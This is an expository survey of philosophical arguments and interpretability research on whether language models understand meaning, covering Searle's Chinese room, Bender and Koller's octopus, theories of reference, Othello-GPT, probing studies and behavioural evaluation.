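The argument does not depend on what the rules are, so Searle takes it to cover every possible program. SIUE's university teaching notes, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, list the premises of a more abstract version he gave later. Programs are syntactic, meaning they work on symbols according to their form. Minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things. Syntax is not enough for semantics, since the same system of symbols allows endless interpretations. Searle concludes that no program is enough for a mind.

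The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. Defenders of the systems reply can say that memorising the rules creates a second system in the same head. Searle replies that this Chinese subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", while the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. Many people share that intuition, but it is what his opponents deny. He accuses them in turn of begging the question, on the grounds that their only reason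 for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. The thought experiment makes a good case that right answers do not prove understanding, but a much weaker case that understanding is absent.

Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and legs. Searle says the camera would only deliver more symbols, which the man could process without knowing where they came from. He also rejects the idea that simulating a Chinese speaker's neurons would produce understanding. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

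Searle believes that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He also allows that people might one day build another kind of machine that thinks. But he claims that nothing understands solely because it runs the right program. It would also need causal powers like the brain's, and he leaves it to empirical research to determine which physical processes have them.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

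Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aimed their 2020 argument at language models directly. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it becomes extremely good at spotting statistical patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. The reasoning is as follows:

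1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them.
2. The octopus receives only the expressions, or what Bender and Koller call linguistic form.
3. Form alone does not reveal what people intend to communicate, or which objects they are talking about.
4. The octopus therefore cannot learn meaning, and neither can a language model trained only on text.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a coconut. If the octopus had to pick out a coconut from other objects, its skill with the word would not help. Knowing which words occur near "coconut" would not help either, because the octopus has never encountered the things those words refer to.

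Searle argues that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever data the program receives. Bender and Koller make the narrower claim that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone. Their argument might therefore not apply to a model trained on photographs of coconuts as well as text, but Searle would treat the photographs as more symbols. Someone who accepts the systems reply to Searle can still agree with Bender and Koller.

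Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about, say, building a coconut catapult. That prediction has held up badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they discuss a more capable octopus whose impersonation the castaways might never detect. This change protects the argument from counterexamples but removes the prediction that experiments could have confirmed.

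The premise about form is also open to question, because language often mirrors what it describes. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened, and words for similar colours may occur together more often than words for dissimilar ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that form and meaning are much harder to separate than Bender and Koller suppose. Still, sharing a structure with the world may not be enough for words to refer to things in it. An unlabelled map might fit two similar coastlines equally well, and its shape would not settle which one it shows.

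### Inheriting reference from other speakers

Referring to an object may not require contact with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence to someone. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke refers to Peano even though he knows of him only from one short article that made the same mistake, and his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel.

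So something other than Luke's beliefs and experiences must connect his word to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. It explains what a word refers to by the word's history. In a simplified version, someone gave Peano the name, other people picked it up, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached Luke. Speakers can also rely on experts. In one of Putnam's examples, a person who cannot tell elms from beeches points at an elm and calls it a beech. The statement is false because "beech" still refers to beeches when this person says it.

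A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read gets the name through the same chain. The people who wrote its training text used words to refer to things, so if the model counts as part of their linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. The model has no access to the word's history, but neither does Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen say that models use language in ordinary ways, which makes them look closer to Luke than to the ants, and that the most obvious reasons for excluding them from the community are unconvincing. They do not claim to have proved that models belong to it.

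Bender and Koller could accept much of this. They argue that a model cannot *learn* what its words refer to, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words may refer to things anyway. Both claims could be true, as they are for the person who confuses elms and beeches.

A harder problem is whether reference needs intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of this requirement, on which Luke must intend his word to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. That would wrongly imply that Luke is talking about Gödel. Kripke required only that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, and is no longer talking about the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can have even this intention.

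Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of a speaker's intention, since developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text. Jessica Pepp argues that no such intention is required, partly because children and people who say a name involuntarily can still refer to its bearer. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald treat models as cultural technologies whose output gets its meaning from the human text behind it. They also point out a difficulty for this approach, which is that a model can draw a picture out of text characters and invent a name for part of the picture, and that name has no earlier use to take its meaning from. They suggest that a model has beliefs and intentions if crediting it with them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour.

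However, reference is weaker evidence of understanding if it requires little. If mechanical repetition is enough, a crude program that strings together phrases from old newspapers also refers to the people it names. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. The causal-history view may explain how a model's words can be about the world, but it gives no reason to think the model has competence, a world model or experience.

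### Meaning as a place in a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on reference. Nobody can point at justice, and no perpetual motion machine could exist, but both terms are meaningful. Even "postage stamp" isn't closely tied to particular objects. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered every possible stamp. People call something a stamp because of its role, which is roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that the cards could be used to buy stamps. On this conceptual-role view, a word's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts.

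Text contains a lot of evidence about these relations, because people relied on them when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning them to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes. The model then did well at giving codes for other colour words, which suggests that it had already learned how the colours relate to each other and lacked only a link to the codes. Because the codes are themselves symbols, the experiment is better evidence that the model had learned these relations than that it had any connection to the colours themselves.

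The octopus lacks part of the conceptual role of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but has other parts. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who did not yet know that water is H₂O, whose concept of water was poorer than a chemist's but still had meaning.

Holism is a well-known difficulty for this view. If a word's meaning depends on all its relations, then learning one new fact about stamps slightly changes the meaning of every connected word, and no two people mean quite the same thing by anything. A natural reply is that roles can be similar without being identical, which fits the gradual picture Piantadosi and Hill favour, but anyone who gives this reply must then say which similarities matter.

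The lack of sensory input is a more specific problem for language models. Ned Block, whose version of the view Piantadosi and Hill draw on, described conceptual roles as mediating between sensory input and behaviour. A text-only model has at best the part between the two. Millière and Buckner add that it is unclear whether statistical associations amount to the inferences Block had in mind. Unlike an association between two words, which only varies in strength, an inference from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree" can be correct or incorrect.

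A word's conceptual role also does not determine what the word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both connect the word "water" to the same other concepts, yet they refer to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this because they regard reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role. But their view leaves the grounding problem unsolved for words like "water" and "Canberra", where reference seems to be a large part of the meaning.

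If they are right, researchers cannot tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Pavlick takes a similar position on grounding, and thinks thought experiments alone are not enough to determine whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

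### What post-training could add

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can refer to the world, but they think a state must also have the right function, because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. If it represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore ask what the state is for. A heart is for pumping blood, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. The frog's state is for detecting flies, because catching flies kept earlier frogs alive, so a response to a bee is an error.

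On this function view, an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- It carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can easily meet the condition about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Models learn about it through a similar chain of reports.

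The selection condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards predictions that match the text, so on the web page with the wrong capital, it selects for internal states that help the model predict "Sydney."

Post-training can introduce a standard other than predicting text. If human raters prefer accurate answers and know that Australia's capital is Canberra, whether an answer earns a reward depends on a fact about Australia. Training strengthens internal states that help the model answer correctly because they carry information about that fact, so those states acquire the function of carrying it. If the model later answers "Sydney", it may have misrepresented Australia, which is a different failure from predicting text badly. States in a model that often hallucinates can still be about the world, just as a heart that pumps poorly still has the function of pumping.

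Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may be enough in limited domains. They rely on the compression argument and evidence that a model trained on Othello moves uses an internal record of the board. Ordinary web text rarely follows such strict rules, so the case for a general base model is weaker. A base model and the assistant built from it could therefore write the same sentence about Canberra but differ in whether their internal states are about the city.

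The function view also implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Neither condition requires senses, since a model can get its information through text and post-training can do the selecting. Adding a camera or a body would not be enough, because connecting the word "dog" to an image of a dog only links two representations, and we would still have to explain why the image represents dogs.

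Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to two real systems. CLIP learned from images paired with text, but they consider it a poor candidate for grounding because its training does not select for tracking the world. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so giving it a body did not change what its internal states were for. They see more promise in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, they note that training these systems ties perception and action to success. A body can then contribute to grounding by making such training possible.

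The weakest point in the argument from post-training is the role of the raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the selection depends on them for its connection to the world. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry whatever anyone believes, but a model loses reward for a false answer only if a rater marks it down. If the raters share a misconception, training will favour states that track the misconception, and it is then hard to say whether the function of those states is to track facts or to track what raters believe. The objection is weaker when a program checks the answers, for example by running the model's code, but most questions about the world cannot be checked this way.

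A commenter on the blog post worried instead that the function view may imply that content is almost everywhere, because engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they explicitly deny that content is enough for understanding. Neurons in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without understanding them.

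*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it makes error possible, since a model's internal state can be wrong about Canberra only if it is about Canberra. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of such states could also match no human concept, because models could track whatever features matter for prediction or reward.

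### How a theory of meaning decides which evidence counts

An experiment that settles the question under one theory of meaning can be irrelevant under another. The table lists what each position counts as evidence and which of the four senses of "understanding" it concerns.

| Position | Evidence that matters | Senses of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Whether the system has causal powers like the brain's | Reference and, arguably, conscious grasp |
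| Bender and Koller | Whether training included anything besides linguistic form | Reference, and competence where they predict failures |
| Causal history | Where the model's words came from, and whether it belongs to a linguistic community | Reference |
| Conceptual role | How the model draws inferences and how its internal states relate | Competence and world models |
| Function | What the internal states track, and what training selected them for | Reference and world models |

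Searle's entry includes conscious grasp because his argument relies on what the man in the room can tell from his own point of view. The three replies to the sceptics do not address experience, so they could all succeed without showing that a model consciously grasps anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a case called "Swamp LLM" that separates the theories. Someone fills an untrained model with random weights that, by an extraordinary coincidence, are identical to those of a fully trained assistant. The two models give the same answers, and all measurements of their internal activity match. On the function view, only the trained model's states are about the world, because nothing selected the other model's states for any function. The causal-history view leads to a similar conclusion, because no chain of use leads to the accidental model's words. On the conceptual-role view, the two models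 mean the same things because their internal relations are the same. Searle would deny that running the program gives either model understanding.

No test of the finished models could settle this disagreement. For real models, the two views differ in practice on whether training records count as evidence. On the function view, a researcher needs to know what post-training rewarded, and may have to judge a base model separately from the assistant built on it. On the conceptual-role view, the researcher can ignore those records and study only the network.

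## What researchers find inside trained models

A language model is easier to inspect than a brain. Researchers can record every number it computes while it processes a sentence, change some of them and run the sentence again. It is still hard to tell whether a pattern in those numbers represents something or only occurs alongside it.

### Reading a state, changing it and checking its errors

Millière and Buckner describe a standard with two conditions and illustrate it with grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. A model that handles such sentences correctly might represent whether the subject is singular or plural, or rely on some cruder pattern.

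The first condition is that the internal state carries the information. To test this, researchers run the model on many sentences, record its activity at one layer, and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It treats the recorded activity as a list of numbers, **x**, and calculates

score = **w** · **x** + b

Training sets the probe's weights **w** and constant b so that the score is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the model's activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

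A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information, so the second condition is that the state affects the output. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they erase the information about grammatical number, leave the rest of the model's activity unchanged, and check whether its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which the verbs did stop agreeing.

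A state must be capable of error to count as a genuine representation, and these tests still do not show that it is. Showing this requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, such as the function view. With such a theory, researchers can examine the model's mistakes. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" and shifting the state to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject as plural.

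### Reading and changing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known use of this standard involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, sometimes in several directions at once, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds a given square.

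Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, turned the game into next-token prediction:

1. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player put a disc, such as E3. The model received no rules and no board, and nothing told it which squares were neighbours.
2. They tested it on new games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another model without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. That model's error rate was 0.02%.
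3. They trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that were themselves small neural networks made errors on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26%, so the probes were not simply working out the board themselves.
4. They flipped a square. For example, they adjusted the model's activity until the probe read E6 as black instead of white, and let the model continue from there. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards.
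5. They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

The impossible boards are the strongest evidence, because the model predicted the moves that would be legal in them even though it could not have seen those positions in training.

Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, so the board seemed to be stored in a nonlinear form, which left room for doubt about whether the model itself represented it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare this to a climate simulation. An expert can find jet streams in the simulation's output, although nothing in the program represents a jet stream, and nobody would say that the program understands them.

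*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so its categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty". This is efficient because the same rules then work for both players. Earlier linear probes had tested for colour and struggled, because a disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's, and a weighted sum cannot compute that combination. With the new categories, linear probes classified almost every square correctly, and changing the model's internal record of the board in these terms also changed its moves.

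Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. They found that all seven learned the board layout and that their board features were very similar. The result therefore does not depend on one small network, but it does not show what a model learns about the world from ordinary text.

### Local rules instead of a single procedure

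Othello-GPT seems to have learned many separate rules, whereas a programmer would probably update the board with one short procedure that checks all eight directions from the new disc and flips any trapped discs. Beckmann and Queloz describe research from 2024 that found a rule for updating certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network detect patterns that make a specific move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has progressed and raise the probability of edge moves late in the game, when they are common.

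The model also appears to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves. Nanda and colleagues suggested that shortcuts take less computation when few squares remain.

The intervention results still stand. Othello-GPT has a world model in the minimal sense, because its internal states mirror the board and its moves depend on those states. Millière and Buckner doubt that this model is coherent enough to meet a stricter definition, and they know of no evidence that Othello-GPT plays through future moves before choosing one. Many local rules can together produce a correct board in every position, so researchers need a separate test of whether a model's picture of its world is coherent.

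### The map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first showed why checking for legal moves is not enough, using a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A model can therefore predict next tokens almost perfectly without having captured the game, although perfect prediction would guarantee that it had.

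Their method looks further ahead and tests for two properties. The first, which they call compression, is that the model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. The second, which they call distinction, is that the model should allow different continuations after two sequences that lead to different situations, and those differences should match the real ones.

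They applied the method to taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models received a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and learned to predict the next direction. One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. In the table, a perfect map would score 1 for both compression and distinction. The last column shows how often a model still completed a valid route when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with other legal ones.

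| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe reads location | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 100% |

The first model found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys without detours, but it usually failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same place. Replacing 1% of its turns cut its share of valid routes to 69%.

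The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each model's directions. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. Occasional slips would not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

A probe could read the random-walk model's location 99% of the time, even though the model's map was incoherent. Good probe results therefore don't show that a model has learned how the streets connect.

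The Othello results depended on the training games in a similar way. The model trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and it coped with detours. A model trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as detours began. There were well over a hundred times as many random games as championship games, which may partly explain the difference. But variety seems to matter too, because skilled players and sensible drivers rarely get into the odd situations that would reveal a gap in a model's knowledge. In the taxi experiment, the routes with traffic variations supplied about fourteen times as much training data as the shortest routes and were used to train a larger model, but the resulting map was no better.

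Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models logic puzzles about how to seat three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this score is mainly of historical interest.

### Good orbits and a wrong law of gravity

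In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also governs falling objects and tides:

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would make the same step from Kepler's laws to Newton's.

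Researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in new ones. Then they gave it a small amount of further training on a different task, stating the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They call this kind of test an inductive bias probe. Many different rules fit any small set of examples, so a model's answers on new cases are evidence of which rules it tends to apply. A physicist who knew Newton's law would need very few examples to learn the force task.

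The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions, but the result looked nothing like Newton's and changed with the solar systems they used. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned separate shortcuts for separate situations. When they ran the same kind of test on Othello models, the models tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that training directly encourages a model to track only the squares that affect the next move.

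A model might contain knowledge that a little further training does not bring out, so failing the test does not prove that the knowledge is absent. The test still matters in practice, because models that did better on it also learned related tasks better.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the experimenters had set up the model. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The model therefore started with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data. It had not fully done so even after training on 20 billion tokens, when it represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the model was unlikely to find a force that depends on distance.

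Liu and colleagues gave the model coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby points started out similar. They also added noise to the positions during training, so the model learned to cope with its own small errors. With these two changes, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

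The physics explains why a shorter memory helped. Over a small time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³ × Δt²

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion and the last adds the pull of gravity. The two latest positions are therefore enough, but only for a model that works out the force. With a long history available, a model can instead fit an ellipse to the past and extend it.

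This is good evidence that training on prediction can lead a transformer to the right law, but the researchers knew which law they were looking for and chose changes that suited it. Nobody has a comparable guide for ordinary text, where a model often needs a long memory.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The models in these experiments each learned one small world, but in 2024 Anthropic researchers looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model then in use. The main obstacle was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, so a single neuron contributes to many unrelated features.

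The researchers separated the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Training also penalises the network unless nearly all the numbers are close to zero at any one time, so each feature tends to get its own place on the list. The method produced millions of features. One responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries and wormholes, and another to the Golden Gate Bridge.

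Beckmann and Queloz describe the team's tests of the bridge feature, which responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge, so it was unlikely to be a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude usually answers that it has none, but this time it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

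This meets both conditions of the standard, and Claude misuses the concept when it calls itself a bridge. But the researchers forced that mistake by pushing the feature far beyond its normal range. Finding the feature active in a mistake that Claude made without this intervention would be more informative. Beckmann and Queloz also note that researchers still debate how reliable sparse autoencoders are, because some of the features they produce fail to carry over to new data or reflect only statistical artefacts.

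### From memorising to a general algorithm

Small language models learn simple statistics first. Trott writes in *How a model got its weights* that their early predictions resemble those based on how often each word occurs. Their predictions then resemble those based on counts of word pairs, and later on counts of longer sequences of up to five words. After that, the models generalise in ways that such counts cannot match.

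Some networks make a much sharper transition, known as grokking. They memorise their training examples, seem to learn nothing more for a long time, and then suddenly start solving new ones. A researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network, a single-layer transformer. They trained it on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network soon got every training sum right but did poorly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%.

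Beckmann and Queloz give a detailed account of the method it had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes 2π*ka*/113, where *k* sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle.
2. It adds the angles for *a* and *b* with the school formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and the matching one for sine. Angles repeat after a full turn, so the wrapping happens automatically.
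3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It repeats this for five values of *k* and adds up the scores.

Using several circles makes the answer precise. For 55 + 71, only the correct answer, 13, scores 1 on every circle. With *k* = 1, 14 scores 0.998, but with *k* = 40 it scores −0.61. Other values of *k* have false peaks elsewhere. With *k* = 2, both 69 and 70 score 0.998, but with *k* = 1 they score almost −1.

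Nanda and colleagues removed this circuit at different points in training, and separately removed everything else. They found that the general method formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised sums. The sudden jump in accuracy came later, when training removed the memorised material, so a network can learn a lot while its test score stays flat.

The network made the transition only when training penalised large weights, which worked against storing every sum separately. This supports the compression argument's claim that limited resources favour general rules. But the experimenters had to add the penalty, and a simple rule generated all the data, so the result does not show that large models reliably make the same transition on the messier problems found in ordinary text.

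### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one token at a time, looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The chosen ending also influenced the words leading up to it.

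The verse experiment is better evidence of planning than the traces of upcoming words in Gemma 2, which Rofin and colleagues explained without appealing to planning. When researchers changed the anticipated word, the rest of the line changed to suit it. Still, selecting a final word and writing towards it is a modest kind of planning, well short of imagining several courses of action and comparing their outcomes.

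### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping how things are connected. They divide it into three tiers, each with its own kind of internal structure.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main example | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Different descriptions of the same thing | Golden Gate Bridge feature | Researchers pushed the feature far beyond its normal range |
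| States of the world | Concepts that together make up a fact, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's board | A closed game with complete information |
| Principles | Many facts under one general rule | Modular addition | A tiny network with an added penalty on large weights |

These findings are evidence for two of the four senses of understanding, world models and competence that transfers to new cases. They do not bear on conscious grasp, and whether the internal states refer to anything depends on the theory of reference. The findings rule out the simplest sceptical view, that models trained on prediction can learn only which words tend to occur together. They also count against assuming that accurate predictions require a coherent world model, since the taxi and orbit models predicted accurately without one.

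### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz caution that a large model rarely has just one way of doing something. It usually has a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, for instance, one pathway in Claude 3.5 estimates the total at about 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they produce 95. When the model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway responds to the word "sport" and favours sports in general, and another responds to his name and favours basketball.

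The mechanisms also vary greatly in quality. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study that separated weights a model uses across many inputs from weights that matter only in a few cases. Removing the specialised weights damaged the model's ability to recite memorised text and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning and its ability to answer from a supplied document mostly intact.

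Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the form of an argument regardless of its subject. But models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms respond to the content. These mechanisms can override the logic circuit, so finding the circuit does not guarantee that it determines the answer in a particular case.

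People take shortcuts too, including when they judge arguments. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They quote Albert Einstein on science's aim to explain as many facts as possible from the fewest assumptions. That is a high standard for everyday human thinking, so the difference may be one of degree. It still matters for trust, because a long run of correct answers could come from one sound principle or from many shortcuts that will fail on an unusual case.

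Overriding a shortcut requires monitoring one's own thinking. Researchers have found features in language models that seem to track a model's confidence or whether it has information about a person or place. Beckmann and Queloz see these features as early signs of such monitoring, but describe them as scattered checks without central control.

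## Testing understanding by behaviour

Researchers have traced only a few of the mechanisms inside large models, so most evidence about what models understand still comes from asking them questions and marking the answers. Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to rely on similar tests, and they have learned to distrust both successes and failures.

### Why right and wrong answers can both mislead

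The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think infants do know this, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the movements to reach it. If so, Piaget mistook poor performance for a lack of competence. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the case as a warning to people who test AI.

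Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In a false-belief task, a character leaves the room, someone moves an object, and the test-taker has to say where the character will look for it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model may give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one even when it can't reply in the required format. Comparisons with people are often uneven too, because people get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

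Clever Hans, the horse whose arithmetic depended on his questioner's body language, is the standard example of good performance without competence. An official German study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both kinds of error in one experiment. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, and had to state the rule as well as produce the new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But for about 27% of o3's correct grids,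 the stated rule was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the answer was the middle colour in the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 stated a different rule: find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer, although the numbers were only arbitrary codes for colours. When the models saw pictures instead, they sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Only 29% of o3's grids were correct, partly because it misjudged their size, while 40% of its rules were the intended ones.

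The comparison with people is incomplete. People saw pictures, and nobody has checked whether they would take numerical shortcuts if they saw numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids.

### Block's lookup machine

No set of questions can rule out the possibility that a machine is answering without understanding. Ned Block showed this in 1981 with an imagined machine that looks up every reply in a table. If the table held every sensible conversation possible in an hour, the machine would do as well as a person in any one-hour test, even one full of trick questions. Block aimed the example at the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed replies from a person's.

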